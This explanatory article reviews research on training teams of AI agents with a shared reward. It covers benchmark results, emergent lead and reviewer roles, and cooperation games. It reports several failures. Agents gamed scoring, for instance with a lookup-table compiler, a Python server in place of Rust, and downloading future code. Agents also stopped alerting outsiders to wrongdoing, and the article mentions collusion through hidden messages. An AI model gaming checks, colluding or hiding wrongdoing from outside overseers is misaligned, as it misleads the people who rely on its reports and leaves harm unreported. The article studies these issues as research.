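where r(k, t) is the reward that agent k earns at step t. For most tasks, 16 organisations make separate attempts. Every token that any agent in an organisation writes then gets the same advantage. As in GRPO, this is the number of standard deviations by which the organisation's total is above or below the group's average. Suppose one organisation earns 1 and the other 15 earn nothing. Every token from the successful organisation gets an advantage of +3.87, and every token from the others gets −0.26. A specialist that did nothing useful in the successful organisation receives the same reinforcement as the one that solved the task, so the formula does nothing to single out free-riding. It also makes the gradient noisy, which the researchers countered with large batches of 200 to 900 groups of attempts.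 The main exceptions to equal treatment are small penalties on messages that contain faulty tool calls.

In tasks about building wealth, an organisation can raise its average result by taking risks that sometimes ruin it. The researchers discouraged this with a different advantage:

A = (1/β) · [ X^β / average(X^β) − 1 ]

where X is the organisation's final wealth as a multiple of its starting wealth. At β = 1 the formula compares wealth directly, and as β approaches 0 it compares logarithms, as the Nash product does. The researchers set β at about 0.26. An organisation that loses everything then gets −3.87 before scaling, whereas the logarithm would give it minus infinity.

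A shared reward alone doesn't encourage agents to work in parallel, because one agent could earn the same total by working longer. Training therefore imposed a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, and counted only what the organisation earned within it. For example, one agent earning 10 points an hour would earn 20 in two hours, while three specialists that spent half an hour planning and then earned 8 points an hour each would earn 36 in total. Finishing sooner helped an organisation only if it would otherwise have run out of time, and in a typical training step between 35% and 50% of attempts ran until the limit.

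Each task also came with a hiring budget of up to eight specialists, and an organisation lost reward in proportion to the number of places it left unfilled. This penalty gave the model practice in working with others, but it also means frequent hiring is not evidence that the extra agents were useful.

The model first learned to imitate 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. Reinforcement learning then ran for 200 steps in 147 environments, covering 30,509 tasks in areas such as software, finance, science and games. In a fifth of the attempts, the chief executive worked alone.

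### Better scores, mostly from more computation

During reinforcement learning, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% across four organisation sizes. By the end, organisations with eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower on average as an organisation than alone. Avalon had therefore learned something about working in this set-up, although some of that may have been how to use its particular tools.

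An organisation also writes far more text than a single agent. To separate the effect of organising from that of extra text, Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-specialist organisation. In another comparison, eight agents worked separately and the same model chose one of their answers. The table gives scores in percent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation, eight specialists | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
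|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (competition proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (software) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
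| Average of all 14 compared | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat a single agent, using the same number of tokens without the organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain. The organisation kept an advantage on JobBench, where agents can divide the work. Separate agents did better at web search, where at least one of eight attempts often finds the answer and the model can recognise it.

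Organisations did worse than a single agent on two software benchmarks, but the evidence is weak. The difference on SWE-Bench Pro is two tasks out of 51, and organisations with two specialists scored 35.3% there. In a betting simulation, the single agent lost about 4% of its money and the eight-specialist organisation lost 23%.

The clearer benefit is speed. The researchers calculated the time for each attempt by assuming a fixed 50 output tokens per second and adding the time for tools. The organisation took about a third as long as the single agent with equal tokens and less than 60% as long as the eight separate agents. On IMO-ProofBench, it averaged 48 minutes per problem, while the single agent took 132. The time limit encouraged this speed by rewarding organisations for getting more done in the same number of hours.

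Working faster doesn't help an organisation if the task is too short to make up for the time it spends planning. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, a single agent led for roughly the first 0.4 hours. Organisations with two and four specialists then overtook it, but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead, respectively. Those with eight specialists finished slightly behind the single agent.

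### Leads and reviewers

The organisations changed their structure during training. In software-building tasks, the share of specialists hired by the chief executive with the title of lead engineer rose from about 1% in the first 80 steps to 11% at the end. Leads did more building than managing. They used 6.5% of their tool calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. The other specialists read the lead's record of work 15 times as often as they read one another's.

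Early plans mostly split a program into components and gave one to each specialist. The share of such plans fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. The share of all organisations that reviewed their own work at least once rose from 40% to 67%. Attempts also became longer, which left more time for a review, but the number of tokens used for reviews per hour more than tripled.

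Some reviews were useful. In one mathematics task, a reviewer found a counterexample to a colleague's lemma, and the team submitted a different proof that received full marks. Other reviews were wrong. One reviewer mistook a ring of four carbon atoms for a ring of three and wrongly corrected a colleague's description of it.

A shared reward gives an agent reason to check another agent's work, because it benefits from any mistake it catches. The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help another rose from 10% towards 60%, although longer attempts may account for some of the increase. The researchers had built in a chief executive, and the base model had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about how companies work, so the hierarchy did not develop from nothing.

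Eight specialists wrote only a little over twice as many lines of code as one. Even if every agent, including the chief executive, had written the same amount, the ratio would have been 4.5. Free-riding could explain some of the shortfall, but so could coordination, which rose from 12% of working time with one specialist to 30% with eight. Eight specialists wrote about four times as much as one when there were many ways to approach the task, but only about twice as much when the task had a fixed specification.

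### Scores that organisations could cheat

The organisations also found ways to earn rewards without doing the intended work. Zarov and colleagues checked the records of attempts every one to three days during training and made 305 fixes across 114 of the environments' code repositories.

When agents had to write a database server in the programming language Rust, one organisation's program started a server written in Python instead. In another task, agents had to write a C compiler, and one agent stored the correct outputs for the practice programs in a table. The researchers had tried to prevent this by renaming variables and changing the spacing, but the table still matched all 518 altered programs. That compiler scored 1,247, while the best honest one scored 289. In a third environment, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts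 ended with exactly that score.

Agents often found another route when researchers blocked one. In one environment, the researchers removed future versions of the code from the repositories, but agents downloaded them from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the other 42.

A single agent could use most of these exploits, so they did not necessarily result from working in teams. But when agents share one reward, a specialist's successful cheating reinforces everything its colleagues wrote in that attempt as well as the cheating. Estimating each specialist's contribution would still reward the cheating, because it did raise R. The designer has to correct the score itself. The researchers found many of the exploits only after organisations had used them, so the model had probably already learned from some of the inflated scores.

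### Cooperation between agents with separate payoffs

Zarov and colleagues also took versions of the model from different stages of training and tested them on games it had not trained on, in which each agent had its own payoff. In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Agents contributed an average of 49% of their money at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

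In a Stag Hunt, at least six of eight agents had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, while an agent that chose hare always received 4 tokens. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not use openly selfish language more often.

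Another game divided eight agents into two teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, put them in a pool for all eight, or spend them to harm the other team. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150–165, then rose to 10–12%. The agents mostly kept the tokens they no longer spent on harm, and never put more than 1% of their tokens into the pool for all eight.

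In the researchers' interpretation, cooperation became more conditional. Agents still cooperated when others could enforce it or when it paid off within the game, but they became less willing to cooperate when it depended on trust. In a fishing game, for example, they kept requesting about the sustainable amount, and the stock never collapsed. In a simulated crew with too little air for everyone, enough members left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, members chosen by a non-binding lottery refused to leave in 2 of 30 runs, and the air ran out.

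The Stag Hunt supports this reading best. The public goods results are less clear, because contributions rose sharply before they fell and ended about where they had started. All the players in these games were copies or near-copies of the same model, so a small rise in caution can lead to more caution, as in the earlier Stag Hunt. Training on a shared reward may have contributed, since the agents never had to decide whether to trust a colleague with different interests, but the experiments don't test this.

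### Refusing to take part without telling anyone

Three further scenarios tested how the agents responded to serious wrongdoing. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored report on an unsafe product. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack in order to pass a test. In each scenario, the agents could alert a person or body outside their group. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten points in training.

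| Scenario | Refusal of the harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Every agent | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at the lowest point, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | Every run | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150, 0% from step 186 |

Refusal therefore stayed nearly universal, but in two of the three scenarios reporting to outsiders fell and did not recover. The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, though this fell to 70% at step 200. The last three measurements in that scenario are less comparable with the earlier ones because a different version of the model played the agents applying the pressure, but reporting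 had almost disappeared by then.

Zarov and colleagues call this the "insularity problem" and suggest that it arose because reporting to outsiders earned no reward in training. The reward formula makes this plausible. A message to a colleague can raise R by helping with the task, but a message to a regulator can't raise R unless the environment rewards it. Under a time limit, it also takes time that the agents could use to earn reward. The researchers plan to try rewarding outside reports.

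They acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate this cause. The missing reward also doesn't explain why reporting in the safety-report scenario returned to its original level at step 190 before falling again. Other features of the training, such as time pressure or the exploits the model had learned, could have contributed. Other researchers had already found that single agents also report less when tasks are more complex or when they have alternatives to reporting. Because the earliest test came after 50 training steps, the results don't show how often the model reported wrongdoing before reinforcement learning began.

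### The comparison that is missing

Zarov and colleagues did not have the computing resources for the most useful check, which would be to train the same model as a single agent in the same environments, with the same amount of computation. Without this comparison, a change in behaviour during training could come from the collective reward or from reinforcement learning in general.

The gap also affects the benchmark results, because Avalon's single-agent mode is not a fully trained single agent. About 90% of the training tokens came from attempts with more than one agent, and a model trained only to work alone might have scored higher alone. The researchers also did not compare the undivided reward with a method that estimates contributions. They showed that organisations can learn without such estimates, but not that they learn as well as they would with them.

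The training also used several orders of magnitude less computation than the largest commercial runs, and the batches were still smaller than the researchers thought ideal for such a noisy signal. It is unclear whether the method would work with hundreds of agents.

A smaller study made some of the missing comparisons. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four copies of a small Qwen model with no chief executive or assigned roles. Each agent worked on its own copy of the task and decided when to send or read messages. Every member received the same reward:

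R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its allowance gets 0.875. Because a failure earns 0 however short it is, a team can't gain by giving up early.

In one task, each agent had a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the full list in order. Teams with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list. Agents rewarded individually gained nothing by sharing their numbers, which were useful only to their teammates. They increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending them.

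In a second task, the agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as the shared reward, because teammates' reports helped each agent earn its own reward. Jha and colleagues also trained single agents with the same number of attempts per update and the same token allowance per agent. A team of six succeeded about seven percentage points more often than six of these single agents searching separately. For teams of four, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

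The shared reward therefore improved cooperation most when agents had information that benefited only others. Jha and colleagues used two simple tasks with one training run per condition, and they did not test how the teams treated outsiders.

### Where the system ends

Jha and colleagues' individually rewarded agents stopped telling their teammates what only the teammates needed to know. Agents in the Avalon organisations, which were rewarded as a whole, similarly mostly stopped telling outsiders about wrongdoing, though they kept talking to each other. If Zarov and colleagues' explanation is right, both happened because the reward did not count the people or agents who would have benefited from the information.

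The effect of a system objective therefore depends on whom the designer includes. Suppose the agents in the two-agent game are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. The sellers' total is W = 4 + 2x + 2y, where x and y are their probabilities of cooperating, so training on W leads both to keep prices high. Now suppose each seller that does so costs the customers 3 points. The total for everyone is

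W + customers' payoff = 4 + 2x + 2y − 3x − 3y = 4 − x − y

Agent 1's gradient changes from +2 to −1, the same as when it learns from its own payoff alone. If both sellers keep prices high, they get 4 points each and the customers lose 6, for a total of 2. If they compete, they get 2 each and the customers lose nothing, for a total of 4. Selfish learning gives the better outcome for sellers and customers combined, because sellers trained on the shared reward learn to fix prices.

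This is collusion, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* defines as "undesirable cooperation in contexts like markets". *New Report* summarises a longer work, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which also describes two other ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goals, and in conflict they fail because their goals differ. A shared reward removes conflict within the group, but it doesn't prevent miscoordination, as the climbing game showed, and it can encourage collusion by making the group better at pursuing its own interests.

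Agents can use the same skills for harmful collusion or beneficial cooperation. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises work by Idowu and colleagues, who call the difficulty of telling the two apart the "boundary problem". Watching individual agents may not be enough, because harmful coordination can arise even when each agent follows the rules that apply to it. Agents may also coordinate secretly by hiding messages in ordinary text.

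The Avalon agents did not collude in this sense. They refused to join the cyberattack, and in the game with two teams they spent less on harming the other side as training went on. But they gave almost nothing to the pool shared by both teams and rarely warned outsiders of danger, as one would expect of agents that had learned to pursue mainly their own organisation's results.

A designer can add outsiders' payoffs to the objective with a weight c. In the example with the sellers, agent 1's gradient becomes 2 − 3c, so the sellers learn to compete only if the customers' payoffs get more than two thirds of the weight given to their own. This requires the designer to know who the outsiders are and what they lose, which is much harder outside a simulation. Rewarding reports is more practical, but a fixed bonus for each report would encourage needless ones, just as a bonus for tool calls encourages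 needless calls. In a training environment, the designer knows whether there is something to report and can reward only accurate reports.
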